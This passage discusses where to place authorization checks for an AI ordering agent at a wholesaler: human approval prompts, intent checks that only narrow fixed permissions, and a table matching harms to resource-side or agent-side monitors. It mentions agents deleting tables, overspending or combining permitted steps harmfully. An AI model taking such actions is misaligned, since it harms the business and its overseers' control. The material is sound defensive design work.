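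An agent-side check can also request a person's approval before the agent acts. A database can only reject an order, but the harness can show the manager "40 kg of salt for branch 7" and wait for an answer. The earlier figures on plans and command prompts suggest that such questions work best when they are rare and in the manager's own terms. Silverlock would reserve them for new or changed templates and for a few high-risk actions that the template already allows.

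But the user's wishes can't be the only standard. The employee in the earlier salary example may have wanted the whole list. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent, which serves many people with conflicting goals. If one customer's intent could set the agent's permissions, that customer could use the agent against the others.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) offers a sensible way to combine the two placements, in which a check on intent may narrow the authority that fixed rules grant but never widen it. If the check gets the manager's intent wrong, it can block a legitimate order or allow a mistaken one, but it can't give the agent access to branch 3. The wholesaler can then improve or replace its agent-side filters without having to reassess the worst the agent could do.

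| Harm | Where to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action, such as deleting the orders table | Resource | The rule needs no conversation and applies on every route |
| Spending over the daily limit | Resource | The database has the total, including orders from other callers |
| Request that the user has no right to make | Resource | The conversation would only confirm that the user wants it |
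| Permitted but mistaken order | Both | The conversation shows what the manager wanted, and the spending limit caps the loss |
| Permitted steps that do harm together | Both | A resource can remember its own requests, but only a monitor around the agent can connect requests to different resources |
| Misuse of data after a permitted read | Both | The resource can withhold data the task doesn't need, and checks on the agent's outputs have to cover the rest |
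| Harmful text in a reply | Agent | No resource receives a request |
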